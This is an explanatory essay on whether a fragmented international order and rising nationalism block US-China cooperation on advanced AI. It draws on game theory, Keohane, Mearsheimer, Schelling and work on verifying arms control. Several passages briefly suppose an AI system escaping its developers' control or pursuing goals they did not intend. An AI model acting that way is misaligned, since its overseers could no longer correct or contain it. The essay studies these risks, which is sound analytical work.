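# How a divided international order and rising nationalism affect cooperation on AI

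## What AI cooperation means and what has changed in the international order

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI systems. Some of the risks from these systems extend well beyond the country that builds them. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, or that escapes its developers' control, endangers everybody. These shared risks are the usual argument for AI cooperation, which means any joint action by states on advanced AI, from exchanging information to agreeing on verified limits. But the two countries are rivals, and the wider international arrangements through which rivals have often dealt with each other are weaker than they were twenty years ago.

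### The terms

Those arrangements make up the international order, which is the set of rules, institutions and habits that states use to manage their dealings with each other. Examples include the UN Security Council and the habit of keeping embassies open in unfriendly countries. Multilateralism is cooperation among many states under shared rules, usually through standing institutions. One such institution is the organisation that detects nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), it has 187 member states and a network of more than 330 monitoring facilities, which no government could easily have placed around the world alone.

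Fragmentation is the shift of trade, investment, research and rule-making from worldwide arrangements to politically aligned groups. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, sees it in AI regulation, where many governments that might have copied the European Union's AI Act have turned to other regional bodies or to direct dealings with Washington or Beijing. A bloc is a group of states that, for political reasons, deal more with each other than with outsiders, as the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies did. "Pax Silica", a US-led group concerned with secure supply chains, may be a newer and looser bloc. Chatham House notes that its members appeal more to shared economic interests than to shared democratic values.

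Sanctions are economic penalties meant to change or punish another state's conduct, as when Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Export controls are legal limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad. In AI, the goods are mainly specialised chips and the machines that make them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the United States controls sales of high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries. Governments usually impose sanctions in response to something a state has done, whereas they use export controls to prevent a state from gaining a capability, regardless of its conduct.

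Nationalism is the view that the nation's interests, autonomy and standing come before international commitments. President Trump acted on it in January 2026 by ordering the United States out of 66 international organisations that, in the White House's judgement, no longer served American interests. A nationalist can still sign agreements that serve the nation's interests.

### From 1945 to 2026

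The victors of the Second World War founded the United Nations in 1945, and within a few years the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and a general trade agreement were also in operation. The Cold War then split much of the world between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two still negotiated, especially during détente, the relaxation of tension from about 1969 to 1979. In 1988 they ran a joint experiment with seismic instruments to work out how to verify each other's compliance with a 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, countries engaged with each other unusually widely. The World Trade Organization opened in 1995, and China joined it in 2001. This engagement gradually declined. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. Washington and Beijing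 began a tariff war in 2018. In 2022 Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States imposed its first sweeping controls on AI chips for China. Since then, according to Chatham House, US withdrawals from bodies such as the World Health Organization have undermined the older institutions, while China has strengthened its own parallel ones. Even so, the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to talk about AI.

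### Five levels of cooperation

Proposals for AI cooperation range from a telephone line to inspectors in data centres, and an argument that defeats one may not apply to the others. It helps to sort them by how much trust each side must place in the other, how much access outsiders must get, and how much advantage a state might lose. Advantage here means relative gains, meaning what one side gains compared with its rival rather than in absolute terms. The levels below run roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

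1. Exchanging information. Officials or scientists tell each other what they know and what they fear. American and Chinese officials did so in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to a further dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This needs little trust, because each side chooses what to say and can discount what it hears. Nobody gets access to anybody's systems, and a careful delegation gives away next to nothing.

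2. Warning of incidents. One government tells another that an AI system has failed, escaped control or done damage, so that the other can protect itself and does not mistake an accident for an attack. The September 2026 summit also produced an agreement to open a channel for such messages, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The sender must trust the receiver not to exploit the weakness that a warning reveals, and the receiver must trust that the warning is true. Outsiders still need no access to a model. The two sides do need a common definition of an incident, and some agreement on which facts go to whom. What a state loses is mostly face, plus whatever a rival can learn from the failure.

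3. Sharing safety tests. States exchange their methods for finding out whether a model can do dangerous things, or they test a model together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. At this level real secrets come into play. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that testers try to draw the best possible performance out of a model, and that the tricks for doing so also help anyone who wants a stronger product. Telling a model to think step by step is one such trick. A good test of hacking ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a score to aim at. Joint testing can require privileged access to the model and the test equipment, and an ill-intentioned partner could tamper with both. Tests for false or biased output carry much less of this risk.

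4. Common standards. States agree on procedures for developers to follow, such as when to report an incident or how to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Writing a standard takes little access, since it mostly records what all parties know already. Keeping one is harder. A rule that delays a release costs the company something, and the cost turns into a lost advantage if the rival's companies ignore the rule, so each government has to trust the other to police its own industry. A state can also bend the drafting towards its own firms. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have done this with standards of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, though they regard such misuse as the exception.

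5. Verified mutual restraint. Each side limits its own AI development or use on condition that the other does, and each has means of checking, which is what verification refers to. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test frontier models for how far they ease access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying them widely. Checking such a rule involves two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute (processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, for training and running AI models) are what their owners say, and they must confirm that nobody is hiding any more of it. Both the access and the possible loss are at their greatest here, because a state that holds back while its rival cheats could fall behind in a contest it believes will settle its security. Trust matters less than one might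 expect, provided the checking works.

That last condition is hard to meet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but argued that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace them. Baker and colleagues (2025) expected that, without much more research, a determined state would get round methods that rely on chips or on devices attached to them. Whistleblower programmes could start almost at once, but their effect would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. For now, the gaps in technology make states more reliant on intrusive access, which rivals are least willing to grant. Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

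The order of the levels is debatable in places. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on standards than on joint evaluations, and they are surely right about voluntary standards that record current good practice. Standards are higher on the list because a standard with consequences restricts what a country's companies may do, while a shared test need not. They also rate research on verification as comparatively easy. This is consistent with putting verified restraint last, because in 1988 the Americans and Soviets could develop measuring techniques together without either side giving up a weapon.

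### Why states that want to cooperate may not

Even if both governments would prefer that nobody take reckless risks with AI, they may still race. One reason is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also block German trade and cut Germany off from its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built up its own navy, British ministers saw it as a threat, because a Germany that controlled the sea could land its army in Britain.

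Something similar may be happening with AI. Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in the United States and China appear to have backed away from stricter rules on large-scale AI, each side for fear of falling behind the other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that China and Russia would see an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a threat to their survival, and might attack its data centres before it succeeded.

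Game theorists study such situations by reducing them to payoffs. Here, two governments each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back on a dangerous line of AI development or to race. The table shows one government's payoffs in two games, with higher numbers being better. The other government's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| Game | This government's choice | Other holds back | Other races |
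|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Holds back | 5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Races | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that races gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side also races. Racing is the better choice either way, so both governments race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Promising beforehand to hold back doesn't change this, because each government still does better by breaking its promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that only the ranking of the four payoffs matters, and that each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Cooperation is hardest when the game has a single round. If the players expect to meet again, each can reward or punish what the other did last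 time, and cooperation may become worthwhile.

Swapping the 5 and the 3 produces the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. Each prefers the stag and will stay if confident that the others will too. But a hunter who doubts them will go after the hare, and the hunt will fail even though nobody wanted it to. Similarly, joint restraint and a race are both stable outcomes for governments, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects the other to do.

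If a government puts the chance that the other side will hold back at *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is therefore the better bet once *p* passes one third. That threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, each hunter gets 4 for the stag, 3 for a hare whatever the other does, and 0 for waiting alone, so *p* has to pass three quarters. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, so racing is the better bet however confident the government is that the other side will hold back.

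Whether embassies, inspectors and a record of kept promises can bring about cooperation depends on which game states are in. They can in a stag hunt, by raising *p*, but not in a one-round prisoner's dilemma unless they also change the payoffs. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited (the 0 in the table) contributed most to the security dilemma, and that states able to survive being cheated could wait to see what the other side did. He also pointed out a difficulty that is not in either game, which is that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a partner that is sincere today may have a different government in a few years.

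Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence is closer to the stag hunt, because losing control of the result would be a disaster for the winner too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends on circumstances. In their model, two evenly matched states are forced to race if they expect little harm from losing control, but if they expect more harm, the same contest can become a problem of trust. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem people use them to explain, so they are probably best used to state a disagreement precisely.

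### Four views, and where they part

There are four competing views on AI cooperation. The first is that it needs a working international order. Chatham House leans this way; it calls cooperation "near impossible" at present and thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis. The second is that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger without repairing much else between them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports this view, warning that AI itself may win the race if the superpowers fail to work together. The third, held by advocates of national strength and alliances, is that the United States and friendly democracies should stay ahead and then press other countries to accept limits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this position. Supporters of the fourth view put their hopes in the UN,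 regional bodies and the middle powers, which are states with influence but without the AI resources of the United States or China.

Much of the quarrel between them turns on questions that evidence can help to settle:

- How divided the world actually is. If trade and research still cross political lines in volume, cooperation has more to build on than talk of a broken order suggests.
- What sanctions and chip controls do to bargaining. They may give Washington something to trade, or they may convince Beijing that any offer of limits is a way to keep China behind.
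- Whether past agreements needed good relations. Treaties that bitter enemies signed and kept would count heavily in favour of the view that a shared danger is enough.
- Whether nationalism binds leaders, or whether a nationalist leader can sell a deal with a rival more easily than anyone else could.
- What the US-China talks of 2026 have produced beyond the announcement of more talks.

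## The view that AI cooperation needs a working international order

People who hold this view think that two governments can both stand to gain from restraint on AI and still fail to agree on it, or fail to keep to it, if they have no regular channels for talks, no source of facts they both trust, and few other dealings that breaking an agreement would put at risk. They don't think states have to like each other to cooperate. They do think that the decline of the institutions that used to supply these things makes AI agreements less likely, however frightening the technology becomes.

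### What institutions do for governments that distrust each other

The theory comes mostly from Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). Keohane, an American political scientist, wanted to know whether the economic arrangements that the United States set up after 1945 could outlast American dominance. He assumed that governments are selfish and distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government's policies happen to suit the others, and nobody needs to negotiate. Cooperation means adjusting policies to what others want, so it arises only where there is conflict or the prospect of it. By that definition, governments need to cooperate on AI because they are rivals over it.

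Keohane borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof to explain why cooperation so often fails. The seller of a used car knows whether it is defective, but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer less than a good car is worth, owners of good cars decide not to sell, and some deals that would have pleased both sides never happen. A government is in the buyer's position when a rival offers it a promise. Keohane thought this problem hurts secretive governments most, because foreigners can't see how they make decisions or how much internal support a deal has.

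Governments can cooperate more easily within a regime, Keohane's word for the shared principles, rules and procedures in an area of international relations. Its rules give members a standard for judging each other's conduct, and its secretariat can give them all the same facts. Officials who meet regularly learn how their counterparts think. Bargaining is also easier, since governments don't have to find a meeting place and settle the basic rules every time a new question comes up. Because negotiators deal with several issues together, a government can give way on one in return for something on another.

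Tying agreements together in this way is called issue linkage, and it also discourages cheating, because breaking one agreement puts others at risk. Keohane imagined a government whose nut and bolt manufacturers want import quotas. The government may well want to grant the quotas if it considers only nuts and bolts. But quotas would violate the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade agreement, and could make it harder for the government to open foreign markets to the country's semiconductors.

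None of this needs an authority above the states. Keohane acknowledged that retaliation is unreliable, because it hurts the state that retaliates, and GATT members had used their formal provision for it only once, to no effect. He put more weight on reputation, since a government with a record of breaking agreements will find it harder to get good ones later.

His evidence has a limit when applied to AI, because he was writing about trade, money and oil, and mainly about the United States, Western Europe and Japan, which were military allies. If one of them broke a tariff rule, the others lost some sales, whereas a state that breaks a rule on dangerous AI might do irreversible damage. That makes it much riskier for its rivals to wait and see what it does.

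### The arithmetic of meeting again

Suppose two governments play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0). Each holds back until the other cheats, and then races forever.

Let *w* be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. It depends on the government's patience and on the chance that there will be a next round. If a government values next year's results at 90% of this year's and sees a 60% chance that the relationship will survive until then, *w* is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A payoff two rounds away gets a weight of *w*², and so on, and the weights of all the rounds add up to 1/(1 − *w*).

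Holding back for ever is then worth 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint pays if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* has to be at least 0.5.

If each side also gains 1 a round from trade, which the other side will cut off after any cheating, restraint brings 4 a round. A cheater gets 6 in the first round, because the trade is still running, and 1 a round after that. The condition becomes 4 ≥ 6 − 5*w*, so the threshold falls to 0.4.

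If there is again no trade at stake and cheating is detected one round later than before, the cheater gets 5 twice before the punishment starts. Restraint is then at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*², so *w* has to be at least the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. The table also includes the case where detection is late but trade is at stake.

| When cheating comes to light | Other business at stake | Lowest *w* at which restraint pays |
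|---|---|---|
| In the same round | Trade worth 1 a round | 0.40 |
| In the same round | None | 0.50 |
| One round later | Trade worth 1 a round | 0.63 |
| One round later | None | 0.71 |

Decoupling, the deliberate cutting of ties with a rival, moves a pair of governments from the first row to the second, or from the third to the fourth. Closing channels delays detection and moves them down two rows. Hostility can also lower *w*. If the government in the example comes to think the relationship has only a 50% chance of lasting another year, its *w* drops from 0.54 to 0.45, and it will keep holding back only if there is trade to lose and detection is prompt.

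On these numbers, late detection does more harm than lost trade. Linked trade would have to be worth 4 a round, more than restraint brings, to get the late-detection threshold back down to 0.5. The size of the trade and the length of a round are assumptions, but a secret training run could go on for months, and a government that learns of it only when the finished model appears has learned too late. The 0.4 also assumes that a government would cut off profitable trade over a training run, and that it hasn't already cut it off for some other reason. If a state expects to lose the trade anyway, the threat of losing it won't deter cheating.

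Clearing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either. At *w* = 0.6, with prompt detection and no trade, two governments that follow the rule get 7.5 each over the whole game, and two that always race get 2.5 each. If one races while the other follows the rule, the racer gets 6.5 and the follower 1.5. This is a stag hunt, in which each government does better by following the rule only if the other follows it too. So a lasting relationship can turn a hopeless game into a problem of trust, which diplomats know how to work on.

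In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Keohane wrote that the future counts for more in such games when players have long time horizons, similar stakes from round to round, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when others change course. With AI, the stakes may be far from similar from round to round. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that AI will at some point do most AI research itself, and that whoever gets there first, even by a small margin, will pull ahead permanently. A government that believes this thinks it is approaching the last round that matters, and embassies and trade deals will do little to make it value later rounds. The payoff from cheating also grows, and if it rises from 5 to 9, the basic threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

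*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives evidence against the idea of a last round. On one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If leads vanish within months, the two countries will keep meeting as near equals, and *w* stays high. Believers in the doctrine can reply that these figures come from a time when people still did most of the research, and that the gap will widen once they don't. The figures can't settle that, but they do suggest that a government would be rash to give up all later rounds for a lead like those seen so far.

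### Why AI may be a harder case than trade

Keohane argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. An existing regime gives governments information and makes bargaining easier, and they can't recover the effort they put into building it, so they tend to keep it even when they would have designed it differently. He drew on work by the economist Oliver Williamson on cooperation among firms that dominate a market. Williamson's model has two stable states, one with a lot of cooperation and one with little, and moving from low to high cooperation requires much better conditions than maintaining high cooperation.

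Worsening international relations make cooperation on AI harder. Trade and air travel had rules long before relations soured, and those rules can survive a good deal of ill will. Governments have no comparable regime for advanced AI, so they would have to build one in conditions that might have been good enough only to maintain an existing one.

Keohane also thought a sudden and severe crisis could push states into creating a regime, as happened with the International Energy Agency in the 1970s. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Chatham House hopes a crisis could do the same for AI. Amadori and colleagues are less confident about waiting for one. They point out that experts disagree so widely about AI that some governments will treat it as a contest they must win, while others see an ordinary industry that needs nothing like nuclear diplomacy. Events may eventually show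 who is right, but by then there may be too little time or goodwill left for an agreement. They therefore want governments to set up ways of coordinating before the argument over AI's dangers is settled. They also mention reports that China had warned its leading AI figures against travelling to the United States, fearing that the Americans would press them for secrets or detain them as bargaining chips. It is hard to see how officials could learn to read each other's intentions if the people who understand the technology can't safely visit.

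In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. The plan he considers would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research and let rivals check on each other. He thinks the United States and China could carry it out together, each bringing in its allies. A war between the two would rule out even basic diplomacy. If both leaderships then came to see AI as a threat to everyone's survival, they would have to reopen diplomatic channels during the war, while each felt pressure to develop stronger AI for the fighting. Barnett classes geopolitical changes as difficult to reverse, but he regards a refusal to accept inspectors as reversible, presumably because leaders can change their minds.

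Even without a war, governments that put off an AI agreement until relations improve will need a more intrusive one. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the low end, the same capability would need about one twenty-seventh as much compute after three years. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller clusters in many more places.

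Barnett only partly supports this view, though. He cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent for invasive inspections between states that deeply distrusted each other, and he asks for only a minimum level of trust. His other geopolitical worry is a world with more AI powers and more states that are not clearly aligned with Washington or Beijing. His plan might therefore work well in a world split into two clear blocs whose leaders still talked, which isn't what people usually mean by a working international order. He also recommends export controls on chipmaking machines to keep chip production easy to track, but these would remove some of the trade that issue linkage depends on.

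Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, is more concerned with what happens to the promises governments make. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race and can repair any harm later. On this reasoning, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in 2025 as a threat to American technological leadership. China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept controls on content but dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. Abiri finds that the same thinking leaves international constraints "deferred, diluted, or displaced". By his reading, the countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety bound themselves only to meet again. The G7's Hiroshima Process, a scheme for reporting on the risks of advanced models, is voluntary.

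Weak texts also have other causes. In 2023 few governments knew enough about frontier models to decide what binding commitments to make. Abiri also concedes that scholars have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and redrafted rules. But race language probably does some harm too. In a stag hunt, each side cooperates only if it expects the other to, and a politician who tells voters that losing to China would be a catastrophe gives Beijing a reason to expect competition.

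Some obstacles would remain even in a healthy international order. Chatham House stresses that governments can't agree on limits without some shared assessment of the risks, and that companies still do most of the testing that could provide one. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which according to Chatham House is less than major AI companies spend in a week. Governments therefore lack information about AI developed in their own countries, and Washington can't vouch to Beijing for facts it doesn't have.

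### The objection that institutions only reflect power

The best-known attack on Keohane's approach is John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95). Mearsheimer is a realist, a political scientist who explains what states do mainly by power and the fear of other states. He thought Western governments were making a mistake by trying to build Europe's security after the Cold War on institutions. In his view, institutions basically reflect the distribution of power. The strongest states create and shape them to keep or increase their share of power. He also thought that states worry about whether others will gain more than they do, so even a deal that benefits both sides can fail.

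If that is right, the view reverses cause and effect. Institutions are weak because the great powers no longer want what those institutions were for, and repairing them wouldn't bring an AI agreement any closer. Chatham House gives him some support in its own account, where it says that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses to. A better forum wouldn't create that incentive.

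Keohane and Martin (1995) asked in reply why major states keep spending resources on expanding some institutions if institutions matter so little. Mearsheimer argued that American policymakers did so because they disliked realism and preferred a more congenial theory. This explanation is awkward for a realist, since it implies that the world's most powerful state acted on ideology for years. But Keohane and Martin also conceded that nobody can enforce international agreements from above, and they expected cooperation only where states have significant interests in common. They wrote that institutions make a difference "in conjunction with power realities". Mearsheimer answered that their theory had become part of realism. Logan agrees in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, and adds that the theory was never an alternative to realism.

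Keohane's evidence suggests that institutions can change what states do even when power and interests stay the same. American dominance shrank during the 1970s, yet the main trade and monetary organisations carried on, and by 1983 the volume of industrialised countries' exports had fallen only in the severe recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. If institutions only reflected power, they should have shrunk with it. However, their members still had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, and in 1971 the United States broke the postwar monetary rules on its own when they no longer suited it.

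The repeated game also supports this view. Two governments with a *w* of 0.6 will hold back if they can detect cheating promptly and race if they can't, even though their power and payoffs are the same in both cases. A realist would answer that no great power allows prompt detection unless it already wants restraint. This objection is serious for verified limits on AI, where detection means letting a rival into data centres. It is much weaker for incident warnings, because neither side gives up any capability by sending one, both may badly want the message to get through, and the lack of a working channel could be the main obstacle.

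## The view that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger

The view that enemies can make useful agreements while remaining enemies starts with *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In it, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin drew together the ideas of a group of American scholars who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960 to discuss how to make the nuclear arms race less dangerous. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), the Eisenhower administration's talks on nuclear tests and surprise attack had failed, and the administration was proposing disarmament plans whose order of steps it knew the Soviet Union would reject.

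According to this view, an AI agreement depends on an outcome that both sides want to avoid and terms that each side can check. Better relations and stronger institutions would help, but governments needn't wait for them.

### What enemies have in common

Schelling and Halperin wrote that a country's military relation with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides lose from a war that neither wants. Arms control could help them avoid such a war, make the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and limit the violence if war came anyway. Two governments could hold back without signing a treaty, and arms control could even mean adding weapons of a certain type when that made both sides safer.

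This was a new idea at the time. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that most people interested in disarmament thought either that it had to wait for better relations or that it would bring them about. Even committed cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about something, but Schelling and Halperin made the bolder claim that the superpowers had common interests in military policy itself, where the conflict looked sharpest. They worried most about surprise attack. If each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, even a government that wants peace may fire first when it thinks war is coming, because it expects the enemy to do so otherwise. Both sides are therefore safer if neither can disarm the other in a first strike, however much they dislike each other.

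*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI. An agreement could lower both the risk of a disaster and the risk that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. The paper argues that cooperation is realistic if the leading AI nations come to understand the dangers of a race.

### When the rival gains more

The best-known statement of the realist worry about relative gains is *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988). Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, thought that states care above all about not losing ground to others, and expressed this in a formula:

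U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is a state's own gain from a deal, W is its rival's gain, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. The state accepts the deal if U is above zero.

If a deal is worth 4 to country A and 6 to country B, U for A is 4 − 2k, so A refuses once its k exceeds 2. B gains more than A, so it accepts the deal whatever its k.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco had left out what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Suppose the deal in the example also spares each side a loss of 50. A then gains 54 and B gains 56. The gap is still 2, but A now accepts the deal for any k up to 27.

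That assumes A is certain that the loss would happen without a deal. If A puts the chance at 2%, avoiding the loss is worth only 1 to A, and the limit falls to 2.5. In general, the limit is 2 + 25*p*, where *p* is A's estimate of that chance.

| Chance of the loss without a deal, in A's view | Highest k at which A accepts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 2% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 14.5 |
| 100% | 27 |

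A government's belief in the danger therefore matters as much as its rivalry. If k is 3, A refuses the deal when it puts the chance at 2% but accepts when it puts the chance above 4%. A much more hostile government, with a k of 10, will still accept if it puts the chance above 32%.

The danger also has to threaten both sides about equally. If the deal prevents a guaranteed loss of 50 for A but 60 for B, the gap in gains grows from 2 to 12, and A's limit drops from 27 to 4.5. A government that expects an AI disaster to hurt its rival more than itself has much less reason to help prevent one.

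It also matters how far off the danger is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race with a similar coefficient, subtracting a multiple of the rival's capability from a country's own. It concludes that countries will race and neglect safety, because they fear a rival's lead now and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) only later. Delay does make a loss count for less. If A values each year at 90% of the one before, a certain loss of 50 in ten years counts as about 17 today, and the limit on k falls from 27 to about 10.7. But 10.7 is still strong rivalry, so delay alone doesn't rule out a deal. The paper's result is bleaker because its measure of a country's security includes only the two countries' capabilities and subtracts nothing for a disaster that hits both.

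### More than two states

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains hinder cooperation when there are only two states, and can turn their relationship into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, joint restraint is worth 5 to each side under Grieco's formula, since their payoffs are equal. A side that races alone gets 3 while the other gets 0, which the formula values at 3 + 3k. Once k exceeds two thirds, racing is better whatever the other side does, so each side will race even if it trusts the other to hold back. Snidal also found that relative gains hinder cooperation much less if the game did not start as a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the game remains a stag hunt if the rivalry is milder, with k below two thirds.

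They matter even less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose a third country, C, takes no part in the deal worth 4 to A and 6 to B, and A cares equally about its position against B and C. A's rivals then gain 3 on average, less than A's own 4, so U is 4 + k and A accepts at any k. If A refused, it would lose its advantage over C from the deal, and B might make the same deal with C instead.

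Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result didn't depend on them (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). For AI, the more practical problem is that the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else, which is close to the two-state case where relative gains matter most. The example also assumes that C gains nothing. That may be true of a deal to share test results, but if A and B agree to slow down and C doesn't, C gains on both. Having more countries therefore makes it easier to agree on exchanges that benefit only members, but harder to agree on restraint unless those countries join.

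### Why checking is hard

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. If shared interests were enough to produce these agreements, they should be more common.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think fear of cheating only partly explains why states seldom agree to limit arms. A state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting the other side inspect its weapons programs. With enough access, inspectors would catch any cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other or even know whether it was aggressive. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely allow that access because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help their government in a war or an arms race.

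Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep to a deal if

[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)]*R* ≥ *sG* − *c*

where *s* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, *d* is the chance that monitors detect a round that fails, *R* is the benefit the cheater loses when the deal collapses, *G* is the gain from new weapons and *c* is the cost of trying. Success soon becomes obvious, so the deal collapses whether the cheater succeeds or gets caught.

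Monitors need a better chance of detecting a failed attempt when a state can arm faster. Suppose *R* is 10, *G* is 30 and *c* is 1. If *s* is 0.2, the condition becomes 2 + 8*d* ≥ 5, so monitors need at least a 37.5% chance of detection. If *s* is 0.3, they need about 71%.

Now suppose that monitoring that detects more than 60% of attempts would also reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by breaking the deal and using what it had learned than by keeping it. In the slower case, any detection rate between 37.5% and 60% will support an agreement. In the faster case, no detection rate will, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

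Coe and Vaynman find this problem in very different settings, including the superpowers' negotiations during the Cold War. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the access to organise its overthrow. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad arms limits without inspections. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which their spies could count without inspections.

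AI is a difficult case by their criteria. They expect that checking must be more intrusive if a capability resembles civilian activity or if states can produce it quickly at many sites, and that it is more dangerous if the capability sits close to other secrets. A data centre running a forbidden training job may look much like one that serves ordinary customers, and the same building may hold model weights and military work. Large data centres are at least hard to hide. In the model, however, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, no matter how tempting it would be to cheat. Better ways of checking could therefore make agreements possible even if governments trust each other no more than they do now.

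### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical AI safety, including research on such methods. For each area, they asked whether joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They rated the risks as follows.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
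|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

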